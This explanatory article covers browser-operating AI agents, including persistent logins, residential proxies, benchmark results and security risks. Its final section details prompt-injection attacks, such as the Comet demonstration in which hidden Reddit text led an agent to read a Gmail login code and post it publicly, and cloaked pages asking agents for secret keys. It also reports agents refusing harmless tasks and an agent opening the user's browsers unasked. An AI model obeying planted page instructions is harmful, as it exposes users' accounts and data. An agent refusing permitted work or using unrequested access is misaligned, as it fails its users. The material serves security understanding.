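# Browser-operating AI agents with a full desktop, kept logins and home internet addresses: capabilities, risks and detection

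## What is a browser-operating agent, and what do a desktop, a kept profile and a home address add?

A browser-operating agent is a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, connected to software that lets it use a web browser. The model processes a web page or a picture of the screen and outputs actions such as clicking, typing and scrolling, which the software carries out. These steps repeat until the task is finished. People use such agents to fill in forms, compare products, collect invoices and book travel. The person setting up an agent may also give it a full desktop (a real or virtual computer with files and other programs), a persistent profile (a browser's cookies, logins, history and settings, kept from one session to the next), or a route to the internet through somebody's home connection.

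A browser-operating agent loads web pages in a real browser and can click buttons, including one that commits its user to a purchase. By contrast, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity typically fetch a page with a bare request, without running its scripts or clicking on anything.

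Suppose a traveller has a ticket for Thursday evening and asks an agent to move it to Friday morning if the change costs less than £60.

### The control loop

Google's *Computer Use*, a guide for developers, describes the loop in four steps, and the guides from OpenAI and Anthropic differ mostly in detail. The controlling software sends the model the traveller's request and a view of the current page, such as the airline's home page. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured instruction such as "click at this point" or "type this text". The software performs that action in the browser. It then captures the updated page and sends it to the model, which chooses the next action. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls this repetition the "agent loop". The loop runs without further input from the user until the model replies with text and no action, or until the software reaches a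 limit on the number of rounds.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) distinguishes agents that read the Document Object Model (the browser's structured outline of a page), agents that work from annotated screenshots, and hybrids that use both. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* is a hybrid. The software can give the model a text list of the page's links, boxes and buttons, each with a reference tag, so the model can request a click on the button tagged "ref_4" without working out where it is on the screen. The tag still works if the page's layout shifts, and the list often takes less processing than a screenshot. The list doesn't help with parts of a page that the site draws as a picture, which may well include an airline's seat map. For those, the model has to use the screenshot and give coordinates.

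Wang and colleagues built a flight-booking form with text boxes, date pickers, drop-down menus, toggles and lists that scroll inside the page. All seven agents they tested completed it. Most tasks in the study took under three minutes, though one agent, Skyvern, needed up to ten minutes for the flight booking.

The model can take several actions before looking at the page again. Anthropic's models can return several actions in one reply, which the software runs in order, stopping at the first failure. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI instead recommends having the model write a small program to drive the browser, so that one reply can hold many actions, with conditions and repeats. In the traveller's case, a single reply could both accept the fare rules and press "Pay". Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a human to approve consequential steps to put the check before each action.

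The software, not the model, connects to the airline, using the computer it runs on, the browser profile someone has loaded and that computer's internet connection. The person or company running the software therefore decides whether to use a full desktop, a kept profile or a home internet address. The same model can work with all of them or with none.

### Where the browser runs, and which address the site receives

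A local agent drives a browser on the user's own machine. An extension such as Claude in Chrome works in the browser the traveller already uses, with its open tabs and logins. A desktop app can instead open a separate browser on the same computer. Anthropic's *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes this arrangement for Cowork, the company's app for delegated office work, and OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a similar one. A third kind, the AI browser, is a whole browser with an agent built in.

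A cloud agent drives a browser on a provider's computer. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that keeps its own cookies and continues working after the user shuts their laptop. Here, "local" and "cloud" refer only to where the browser runs. With these products, the model runs on the developer's servers in both cases, so page text and screenshots from a local browser still go there.

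The difference matters to websites because of internet addresses. Every request to a site comes from an IP address, a numeric label that tells the site's server where to send its reply. Each block of addresses belongs to a network, such as a home broadband company, a mobile carrier, a university or a hosting firm, and anyone who runs a site can look up which one. The address does not name a person. According to OpenAI's *IP egress ranges*, a match with one of the company's published addresses identifies an OpenAI-operated network, not a specific user.

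If the traveller's agent runs locally, the airline's server receives the same home address as when the traveller browses in person. If it runs in the cloud, the server normally receives a datacentre address, which belongs to a hosting or cloud company. Site operators tend to distrust these addresses because bots shop for flights from rented servers in bulk and few people do. Datacentre ranges are also publicly listed and easy to block, as Rijo explains in *Explaining residential proxy* (2026). OpenAI warns its users that a site that works normally in their own browser may reject the cloud browser.

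An internet address alone can determine whether a website blocks a bot, as Fayolle and colleagues found by accident. Their simple download tools, which openly identified themselves as automated, got into a test site behind a free bot defence from Cloudflare, a company that protects a large share of the web. After checking their logs, the researchers concluded that the defence blocked only traffic from known datacentres, whereas theirs came from a university.

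A browser in the cloud also doesn't always show a datacentre address. During the same experiments, in January and February 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent always connected from a single network, and a reputation service classed 88% of its addresses as hosting. The cloud versions of two other agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, connected through 35 and 34 networks respectively, and the service classed only 2% and 1% of their addresses as hosting. Fayolle and colleagues attribute this to the US household connections that both companies advertise.

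### Adding a full desktop

With only a clean browser, the agent can look up Friday's departures and their prices. It can probably open the booking if the traveller gives it the reference number. The traveller has to type in anything the agent needs from outside the web page.

A desktop removes that limit. The virtual computer in Anthropic's guide comes with the Firefox browser, an office suite, text editors and a file manager. Developers usually add a command line, which lets the model run programs directly. An agent with these tools could open the PDF of the original ticket to find the booking reference, check a calendar file for a Friday meeting, save the new boarding pass and correct an expenses spreadsheet.

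How much an agent with a desktop can damage or leak depends on which computer it can access. Anthropic runs Cowork's cloud sessions in a temporary, isolated environment that it destroys when the session ends, and which by default cannot reach the user's own network. An agent there can damage or leak only what someone has given it access to. On the user's own computer, that may be nearly everything. In the local mode of ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for delegated tasks, the agent works directly across the user's files and applications, according to Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*. However, a Cowork cloud session can also reach local files and the user's browser while the desktop app is open and connected, according to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*.

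### Adding a profile that stays logged in

Websites remember visitors with cookies, small files that a site stores in the browser and the browser sends back with each later request. When the traveller logs in to the airline's site, the site issues a session cookie. Any browser that sends this cookie can then access the account without the password, until the cookie expires or the site cancels it. A persistent profile stores these cookies, among other things.

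With the airline's cookie in its profile, the agent no longer needs a booking reference. It opens the traveller's account, finds the Thursday ticket and changes it. If the account holds a saved card, the agent may also be able to pay the fee. The £60 limit then depends on the model following its instructions and on any confirmation step in the software. OpenAI has designed its cloud browser to ask before it confirms a booking or makes a payment.

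Providers try to keep passwords away from the model. In OpenAI's cloud browser, the user types passwords into a separate form that the model cannot read, and the browser then stores the cookies but not the password, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* explains. This does not limit what the agent can do once it is inside the account, and Notebookcheck points out that the open session stays on a computer at OpenAI until it expires or the user clears it.

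What an agent can reach depends partly on which accounts are in its profile. Cowork's browser lets users copy their logins across one site at a time, and leaves out banking, email and single sign-on services (one login that opens many sites) unless the user chooses to include them. Anthropic does not give its reasons, but an email account receives the password-reset messages for most of a person's other accounts, so an agent with access to it could get into those accounts too. OpenAI advises developers building their own agents to start from a fresh browser profile or an isolated desktop, because the content of a page can influence the model.

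### Adding a household's address

A residential proxy is a service that relays a customer's traffic through a device on a household's internet connection. The request goes from the customer to the proxy company's gateway, then to a phone, computer or television in somebody's home (the exit node), and then to the website. The reply returns the same way. The website receives the household's internet address, which a consumer broadband company issued.

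A home internet address changes what the airline can see about its visitor, but not what the agent can do on the page. A request from a rented server now appears to come from a home, so a defence that relies on lists of datacentre addresses lets it through. A kept login makes the home address more useful, because an account that its owner always uses from home may look suspicious when it connects from a hosting company. An agent with a desktop, a kept profile and a home address has the traveller's documents and account, and the airline has little reason to think that anyone but a customer at home is changing a flight.

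A local agent also shows a home address, but it is the traveller's own, whereas a residential proxy's address generally belongs to a stranger. The proxy therefore involves more parties in the errand than the traveller may realise. The traveller wants the flight changed and stands to lose money if it goes wrong. The agent's provider wants the task to succeed and often runs the computer and holds the session. The airline wants the sale, but it also wants to decide which automated visitors it serves. OpenAI leaves that decision to the site. Its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that the cloud browser signs its requests so that a site can recognise it and let it in or refuse it. An operator who hides an agent behind a household address makes a refusal harder to enforce. The proxy company earns money on the traffic it carries. The household has no interest in the flight, but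 its address appears in the airline's records.

### From scripts to agents

Automated browsing is much older than language models. Tools like Selenium, Puppeteer and Playwright let a programmer control a real browser with a script, and many of today's agents still use them to carry out their clicks. A script handles only what its author foresaw. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, scripted browsers failed whenever a site presented a challenge the script had no instructions for. In an agent, the language model chooses the next step based on whatever appears on the page.

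Anthropic opened computer use to developers as a beta in October 2024, and OpenAI released a browser agent called Operator in January 2025. Operator was a preview of ChatGPT Agent, according to HUMAN Security's *ChatGPT Agent*, and OpenAI retired it after building it into the newer agent. By August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison had found cryptographic signatures on ChatGPT Agent's requests. Google's preview of its own computer-use model is dated October 2025. That month OpenAI also launched Atlas, an AI browser whose agent worked in the user's current browsing session, including any logins. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other applications.

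Some of those limits did not last. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that ChatGPT's desktop app could use local files and applications, and its *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave August 9 as the date Atlas would stop working. At first, the cloud browser that came with ChatGPT Work could open only public pages and could not sign in or make payments, according to the July version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. On August 25 OpenAI added the sign-in form, along with sessions that persist from one task to the next. Anthropic moved computer use out of beta the same month. Its *Tool reference* lists test versions from January and November 2025, then a stable version dated August 1, 2026, alongside the company's first dedicated browser tool.

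Desktops and kept logins are ordinary features of the largest developers' products, most of which are less than a year old in their present form. Home internet addresses come instead from companies such as Browser Use and Skyvern, which offer them with their cloud browsers, and from proxy services that anyone running their own agent can buy.

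## How well do these agents work on real websites, and what does access add?

The traveller's agent can fail to move the flight because it misreads the fare rules or because the airline's site blocks it. Failures of skill, such as misreading, become rarer as models improve, but access depends on things a better model doesn't change, such as the internet address a request comes from and whether the browser holds a valid login.

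An agent may book the wrong flight because it lacks skill or because a website blocks it, so the two kinds of failure are easy to confuse. The AI laboratories' newest scores come from offline tests, where no outside website can block the agent. Tests on live websites measure skill and access together, and the best results on them range from 33% to nearly 98%.

### How the tests set and grade tasks

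The best-known test of computer use is *OSWorld*, which the research group XLANG Lab first released in April 2024. It has 369 tasks in ordinary desktop software, including a browser, an email program and an office suite. A typical task takes a person about two minutes. A script sets up the computer, the agent attempts the task, and another script inspects the result and marks it pass or fail.

XLANG Lab released OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld benchmark, in July 2025 (*Introducing OSWorld-Verified*). According to Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards*, it includes fixes users had requested, and the benchmark team runs the models itself under consistent settings. The human baseline is 72.4%, and about ten models had passed it by June 2026, according to gentic.news, a site that tracks AI agents. In August, Claude Fable 5 led Yutori's list with 86.0%.

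Online-Mind2Web tests agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites. Its "hard" tasks start at only 11 steps. Either an automatic judge or people decide whether an agent succeeded, and in August an agent called Hark led the human-graded entries with 97.7%. But the tasks mostly involve finding information, as *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out, so an agent could score very well without ever changing a booking.

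By 2026 the best models had little room left to improve on tests this short. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) therefore introduced 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to submit an expenses claim. It reads a guide to the company's rules, fills in an old-fashioned reimbursement portal, takes the amounts from messy receipts and matches them against emails and bank records. It also has to find the employee's details in an earlier report. Partway through, a new email changes what the claim should contain. If the evidence is inconsistent, the agent is supposed to ask the user, played by another language model.

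Tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. Scripts check most of them, while a language model judges things like whether an email suits its context, and these judgments make up 11.5% of the total score. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints the agent passes. The strict score, which Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* uses for its chart, counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint. The strict score is closer to what the traveller cares about, because a flight change to the wrong date is useless even if everything else is right.

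### Scores in late 2026

When XLANG Lab published OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model, with a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached a strict score of 41.7%, according to AnotherWrapper's *OSWorld 2.0 (Strict)*, and a partial score of 77.9%, according to launch figures reproduced by Tabbit. If both figures describe the same runs, Fable 5.1 earned about 62% of the available credit on the tasks it failed. Users may find it harder to notice a failure when the agent has done more than half the task than when it never started.

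Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports the newest scores, which are partial scores on OSWorld 2.1, a revision of the same test. Fable 5.2 scored 89.3%, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 (87.2%) and Fable 5.1 (83.5%), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (81.5%) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (79.5%). Fable 5.2 missed about a third less of the available credit than Fable 5.1 did.

Anthropic's table gives no human score for comparison. While building OSWorld 2.0, XLANG Lab had two people work through each task from start to finish to check that it was solvable, but this doesn't show how often an ordinary office worker would satisfy every checkpoint. For a rough comparison of speed, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model takes about 40 minutes per task in simulations, down from 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

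Not all of the rise since June comes from better models. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on the August version of OSWorld 2.0, seven points lower than on OSWorld 2.1. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.4% in the figures Tabbit reproduces but 70.2% in OpenAI's table, which covers fewer tasks. OpenAI notes that it used the official settings for Claude, whereas Anthropic used modified tasks and grading in its technical report on Fable 5.1. With such differences in testing, a five-point lead in one company's table could easily disappear in another's.

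The OSWorld figures in both companies' tables come from the "offline set", a selection of tasks that need no internet access. An agent doing these tasks won't encounter an airline's bot defences or be logged out by a real company. The scores are good evidence that the best models can operate software for long stretches, but they don't measure how often live websites would allow them to do so.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and highlights its result on another test, Agents' Last Exam. The test contains more than a thousand tasks suggested by professionals in 55 fields. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) explains that agents work in real software and graders compare the files they produce with hidden reference answers. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable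 5.2. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% in September, so GPT-6.2 Astra should be at about 64.5% if that figure still holds.

GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Fable 5.2 is less certain than it looks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. The test is also a poor guide to browsing. XLANG Lab found that only 34% of its public tasks name graphical software as the main tool. An agent can do much of the rest with typed commands.

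Agents scored lower on everyday office chores in ShellBench, a test launched on 24 November by the OpenClaw Foundation with several outside research groups. *Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) describes 100 tasks, such as reconciling expenses and booking venues, set among outdated records and long email threads. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 12 models, completed 62.5% of the tasks.

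### How small errors add up

An agent can get almost every step right and still fail many long tasks. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that is 98% reliable per step would complete a 30-step task about 55% of the time. At 99.5% reliability, it would succeed about 86% of the time.

| Steps in the task | 98% per step | 99.5% per step | 99.9% per step |
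|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 95% | 99% |
| 30 | 55% | 86% | 97% |
| 100 | 13% | 61% | 90% |
| 318 | 0.2% | 20% | 73% |

Tasks in the original OSWorld take about 30 steps on average. The last row shows the average number of actions Claude Opus 4.7 took per OSWorld 2.0 task when limited to one action at a time. It completed 13.9% of those tasks in full. Under the formula, that completion rate corresponds to a reliability of about 99.4% per action, so even a small error rate per action can leave most long tasks unfinished.

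Real agents don't fit the formula exactly, partly because they can notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent with a 2% error rate catches three out of every four mistakes before they do lasting harm, only 0.5% of its steps cause such harm, and its chance of finishing a 30-step task rises from 55% to 86%. XLANG Lab found little of this in the models it tested in June, which spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing them. More often they forgot a condition, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked, or didn't check the result.

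Mistakes also aren't independent. If the agent picks the wrong Friday at the start, it can carry out every later step correctly and still book the wrong flight. And a long run may result from failure rather than cause it. Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a median of 64 actions when it succeeded and 120 when it failed, often because it kept retrying something that wouldn't work.

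Even so, the data fit the general pattern that agents fail more often on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes. Changing a flight is a small job by comparison, but if it takes 25 actions and the agent gets each one right 99.5% of the time, it will still get about one flight change in eight wrong.

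### What happens on live websites

*ClawBench* is the closest of these tests to the traveller's errand. Zhang and colleagues collected 153 everyday tasks, such as making purchases, booking appointments and applying for jobs, on 144 live websites. The agents used the real sites, but the researchers' software intercepted the final request, which would have placed the order, before it reached the site. A language model then compared what the agent had tried to submit with what a person had already submitted for the same task. Human reviewers agreed with the model's verdict on 93% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85% of GPT-5.4's.

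Sonnet 4.6 did best of the eight models, completing 33.3% of the 153 tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. Sixty-eight tasks were not solved by any model. These models date from early 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra could do now. The reasons for failure are more useful, because several were unrelated to understanding the page. Bot defences stopped some runs, and in others the model refused a harmless task because it seemed too consequential. GPT-5.4 averaged only 13 actions per task, which the researchers attributed to giving up early.

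Many runs also stopped at the last confirmation page. *ClawBench* reasonably counts these as failures, since the user had asked for an order. But products such as OpenAI's cloud browser deliberately stop there to ask the user. An agent that waits for the traveller to approve a £60 charge would therefore score lower on this test than one that pays without asking.

The access problems would probably be worse outside the test, because the researchers excluded sites with geographical restrictions and tasks that required a code sent to a phone or a check of a government ID. On the other hand, every run started with a fresh browser profile, so the agents had no existing logins to rely on.

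A later test on live sites produced a much higher score. Browser Use's *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 80% of the company's 100 web tasks, 12 percentage points more than GPT-5.5. The tasks cost $580.87 in model fees, or nearly $6 each. Browser Use sells browser agents and chose the tasks itself. They include a lot of searching and extracting information as well as form filling, so it's hard to tell how much of the higher score comes from a better model and how much from a different mix of tasks.

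In September 2026, the technology news site TechRadar reported on a study by Decodo, a company that sells proxy services (Hale, 2026, *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*). The study's results were less encouraging than the benchmark scores, but it measured something different.

*Agentic Capability Report* (Kazlauskas, 2026) scored 45 tools on ten capabilities, such as filling in forms, remembering earlier sessions and completing a purchase. A tool earned two points if its maker's documentation clearly described the capability, one for a partial or implied claim, and none if it wasn't mentioned. Decodo then tested the most important claims and deducted points where a tool fell short. Claude for Chrome and Amazon Nova Act shared first place with 18 points out of 20, which means their makers describe nearly every capability on the list, not that the tools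 succeed 90% of the time.

Purchases had the lowest average, at 0.43 points out of two. Kazlauskas attributes this mostly to liability, since few companies want to answer for an agent that buys the wrong thing. A low score may therefore mean that a company chose not to offer purchases, even if its model could make them. The hands-on part of the study is closer to a test of skill, but it is small, and Decodo lists deductions for only five tools. Fellou, an AI browser, got stuck on complex layouts, went round in loops and failed at CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from bots. The coding agent Devin finished two tasks out of ten. These results don't give a success rate for agents in general.

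Results like these also go out of date quickly. Zecchini began testing agents on websites in November 2025 and warns in *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (2026) that a task that failed in December may work now, while a new model may fail in a new way. Part of the difficulty comes from the websites, and Zecchini argues that pages built to accessibility standards, with proper labels for screen readers, are also easier for agents to use.

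### Why operators want stable addresses and kept logins

An agent running in the cloud may never load a page, however good its model is, because many sites treat traffic from datacentre addresses as suspicious. The operator can ask the site for permission, run the agent on the user's own computer, or route its traffic through somebody else's home internet connection.

Sites also often use a visitor's internet address to guess which country they are in, and choose the language, prices or stock to match. If the traveller lives in Manchester and the agent's browser runs in Virginia, the airline may show fares in dollars or send the agent to its American site. Some streaming and shopping sites don't serve foreign visitors at all. Browser Use's *Stealth Browser Infrastructure* advertises a choice of country for this purpose, along with persistent profiles and the ability to get past bot protection.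 The page is good evidence that customers can buy these features, but not that the features work.

A third problem appears after login. AWS's *Customize AI agent browsing with proxies, profiles, and extensions*, which describes a cloud browser for business customers, explains that healthcare and financial portals check whether a session keeps coming from the same address. AWS's own addresses rotate, so these portals repeatedly made agents log in again, which interrupted long tasks. The check is useful because a sudden change of address is one of the few signs a site can see when a thief has copied a session cookie.

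AWS lets customers route the browser's traffic through their own proxy server with a fixed IP address. The customer can then ask the portal's owner to add that address to an allowlist, a list of addresses the site admits. This doesn't require a home connection, because an office or a rented server can supply a fixed address.

A residential proxy may even make this problem worse. The owner of the exit node can switch it off or carry it out of the house, and the next request may then leave through a different home. An operator who wants to look like an ordinary customer needs a home address, and that address must also stay the same to keep a bank session open. These are separate requirements, though proxy sellers may offer both.

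Kept logins save time and remove steps that can go wrong. Before AWS added persistent profiles, each session in its browser started blank, and the agent had to log in and find its place again. If logging in takes five steps of a 30-step task, skipping them raises the chance of success from 55% to 60% for an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time. More importantly, the agent can avoid some logins it could never finish alone, such as those that need a code from the user's phone.

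There is less evidence on how well agents use accounts once logged in. MyPCBench tests agents on a simulated personal computer with logged-in accounts across 17 web applications. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 62.0% of the benchmark's 184 tasks perfectly, according to Yutori. The same model completed 20.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, but those tasks are much longer, so the difference doesn't show that logins helped.

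### Four combinations of profile and address

An operator chooses the profile and the address separately. The table shows what each pairing allows, assuming the same model and the same skill.

| Profile and address | What the agent can do | What may still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh profile, datacentre address | Read public pages and fill in forms on sites that accept cloud traffic | Blocks on datacentre addresses, the wrong country's pages, anything behind a login |
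| Kept profile, datacentre address | Work in the user's accounts on sites that accept cloud traffic, and continue while the user's computer is off | Blocks on datacentre addresses, and forced logouts if the address changes |
| Fresh profile, home address | Read public pages that a site refuses to datacentres, including local versions | Logins, and checks on things other than the address |
| Kept profile, home address | Work in the user's accounts from what appears to be a customer's home | Logouts if the exit node changes, and checks on the browser or on behaviour |

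With a fresh profile and a datacentre address, the traveller's agent could look up Friday's fares if the airline accepts visitors from cloud servers. It could also change the ticket if the airline asks only for a booking reference and a surname. This arrangement is the most limited, but a mistake also does the least harm, because the agent can only get into accounts whose details the traveller types in.

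OpenAI's cloud browser works roughly this way, with a kept profile and a datacentre address. The agent can open the traveller's account and change the flight overnight if the airline allows it. If the airline recognises the address and has agreed to accept it, the agent can do almost everything the traveller needs.

A fresh browser profile with a home internet address suits people who want to see public pages as an unidentified local customer would, for example to compare prices. The agent can't reach the traveller's booking this way unless it logs in, and a login from an unfamiliar browser may well trigger extra checks.

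With a saved browser profile and a home internet address, an agent can use the user's account from an address that looks normal for it. The match is best when the address belongs to the user's own home. If a residential proxy supplies one in another city, a site with careful checks may flag the change of location as suspicious. For a single user's errands, running the agent in the user's own browser is therefore simpler and better for access, although the computer has to stay on.

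It is unclear how much each pairing adds to an agent's success rate. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same browser configuration, so their scores can't show the effect of a different address. XLANG Lab hosted its own copies of websites partly to avoid bot defences, but still sent all web traffic from its test machines through a residential proxy. Researchers would have to run the same agent on the same live tasks with each of the four pairings to measure the effect.

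### Which uses need a stranger's connection?

Accessibility is among the best reasons to build these agents. Someone who can't use a mouse, or who can't complete a badly labelled booking form with a screen reader, could ask an agent to do the task. The OSWorld paper lists accessibility as one of the main hoped-for benefits. This use requires the person's own accounts and often their files. It doesn't require a stranger's home internet connection, because the agent can run on the person's computer and use their own connection.

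The same goes for most errands that a user has agreed to. If the traveller wants the work to continue with the laptop shut, a cloud browser with a kept profile and a declared address is enough wherever the site accepts it. Some sites won't, and the traveller can fairly complain, since the airline would have served the same request from the traveller's home. Routing the cloud browser through the traveller's own home connection would solve that without involving another household, but it would still override the airline's choice about automated visitors.

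Businesses have strong reasons to want stability from one session to the next, but weak reasons to want a home internet address. A clinic that sends an agent to an insurer's portal each morning already has an account and a relationship with the insurer, and can give it a fixed address to admit. A shop testing its own checkout has an even easier task because it controls the site and can let its test agent through. AWS gives the example of a test that fills a shopping cart in one session and checks in the next that the goods are still there, which requires a kept profile but no special address.

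A home internet address is most justified when the operator wants to know how a site treats ordinary people and has reason to think it treats known visitors differently. For example, a consumer group might suspect that a shop charges more in some neighbourhoods, or an advertiser might want to check whether a fraudulent page shows harmless content to datacentres and a scam to everyone else. Announcing the visit would defeat the purpose, and the site would soon recognise a fixed address.

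Even these investigators don't necessarily need to use strangers' home connections. A consumer group can recruit volunteers in the neighbourhoods it is studying, tell them what traffic will pass through their connections and let them stop whenever they like. This is slower and more expensive than buying access to a large pool of homes, and it may not reach enough places for a big study. If a commercial pool is the only practical way to reach them, using one can still be legitimate, provided the households in it have knowingly agreed to take part.

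## What can go wrong for the person whose accounts the agent holds?

A logged-in agent can harm its user by making a mistake or by following instructions that an attacker has planted on a page it reads. Planting such instructions is called prompt injection.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of web pages all as text, and no label reliably marks which parts it should follow. Developers train their models to ignore instructions on web pages, and the models usually do.

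### How text on a page becomes an action

Suppose the traveller asks the agent to check what other passengers paid to change their flights before it moves the ticket. The agent opens a travel forum where an attacker has posted a reply containing instructions for AI agents. The controlling software sends the page to the model along with the traveller's request, as it does in every round of the loop. If the model treats the attacker's instructions as part of its task, it might open the traveller's email, which the browser is already logged in to, and search for a particular message. It could then post what it found where the attacker can read it, such as on the same forum. It may still change the flight afterwards, so the traveller notices nothing.

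The attacker doesn't need to know the traveller, own the forum or break any encryption. The passage can also be hidden from people, as white text on a white background or in a part of the page's code that browsers don't display. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* lists later attacks that used screenshots containing instructions people couldn't see.

In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated this pattern in *Agentic Browser Security*, using Comet, an AI browser from the search company Perplexity. Both worked for Brave, a rival browser company that was developing its own agent. They hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. A user then clicked Comet's button for summarising the page and did nothing further. The agent copied the user's email address from their Perplexity account page and requested a one-time login code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was logged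 in, read the code and posted the address and code as a reply on Reddit. An attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account.

This was a single demonstration that the researchers could refine until it worked, so it gives no success rate. The flaw was also hard to fix. Perplexity made a first repair within two days of the report in July, but retesting showed it was incomplete. A second repair appeared to work in mid-August, but after publication the researchers found that Comet was still partly vulnerable. Perplexity had also hired a security firm, Trail of Bits, to test the browser before launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that could extract private information from a user's Gmail.

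Browsers normally keep websites apart with the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one site from reading data on another. The policy restricts web pages but not the person using the browser, who can read an email and type its contents into a forum. An agent can do the same. In the Comet attack, the agent opened Gmail and Reddit in the ordinary way, with a valid session cookie for each, and copied information from Gmail to Reddit. The policy didn't block this because no script on Reddit read data from Gmail. Chaikin and Sahib therefore call the policy "effectively useless" against this kind of attack.

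### How each grant enlarges the damage

A hostile page can steer the agent to the wrong fare or a fake payment form even with a fresh profile. It can also take anything the traveller typed in for the errand, such as a booking reference. If the profile is persistent, the page can reach every account that is still logged in. Email is probably the worst of these to lose, because an attacker can use it to get into the others.

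A kept profile can also carry the effects of an attack into later sessions. Some agents save notes from earlier tasks, and a hostile page may add false information to them. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) cites earlier research in which planted documents triggered harmful actions long after the agent had read them. Other changes survive even if the user deletes the profile. If an agent sets up a rule that forwards the user's email to a stranger, the rule stays on the mail provider's servers until someone removes it.

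An agent with a full desktop can also reach whatever is on the computer, such as tax returns, passport scans, and the contents of a password manager if the user has left it unlocked. With a command line, the agent may be able to connect to other devices on the same network, such as a backup drive or the router.

Giving an agent a command line can also give it the user's browser. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5, running in a coding tool on his computer, to find the cause of an unwanted scroll bar. When he came back a few minutes later, he saw it open a window in his regular Firefox and then one in Safari. He had not told it to use a browser and had thought it couldn't control one. The agent was only investigating the scroll bar, but a hijacked agent with the same access might have used his logins.

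A home internet address can make others less likely to notice that an attacker is directing the agent, though it doesn't make the agent more likely to obey one. A bank might ask for a new code when a session comes from a hosting company, but it doesn't have that reason to ask when the request comes from the customer's own browser at their usual address, even if an attacker wrote the instruction. The bank's records will also look as though the customer made the payment, which could make it harder to dispute.

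The size of this effect is hard to judge, because banks keep their fraud rules private and also consider things like the amount and whether the payee is new. An address from a residential proxy could even raise suspicion if another customer has used it for fraud.

### Pages that only agents receive

Checking a page before sending an agent there doesn't help if the site shows people and agents different pages. Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, built a small website to test this. People who opened it received ordinary technical documentation. When the server recognised an agent, from signs such as automation software or a datacentre address, it sent a page with a request to prove its identity using a secret key stored on the user's computer.

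Zychlinski tried this attack on the coding tool Cursor with Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it succeeded with all three models. The test used one site, which Zychlinski controlled, and the paper doesn't report how many times each model was tested. Cursor is also not a browser-operating agent in the usual sense, and all three models are now old. The result shows that the attack can work, but gives little evidence of how often it would work today.

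An agent with a home internet address lacks one of the signs such a site looks for, so it might be sent the harmless page. The site can still examine the agent's browser and behaviour.

### How often attacks succeed

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures for browser agents, starting with the August 2025 pilot of its Chrome extension. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with the agent acting without asking for approval. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Willison called the 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate". In one successful attack, an email posed as a request from the employer's security team, and the agent deleted the user's emails without checking. The new safeguards stopped that attack.

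By November 2025, the attack success rate had fallen to 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. Anthropic measured this by testing the extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. The company still described a 1% rate as a meaningful risk.

The 1.4% success rate depended heavily on the attacker. Anthropic later collected stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that these attacks succeeded 16.7% of the time against the same model with the best safeguards of November 2025. The company had also changed some test settings and its grading, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable. But a user who took 1.4% as the chance of a successful attack in November would have been far too confident.

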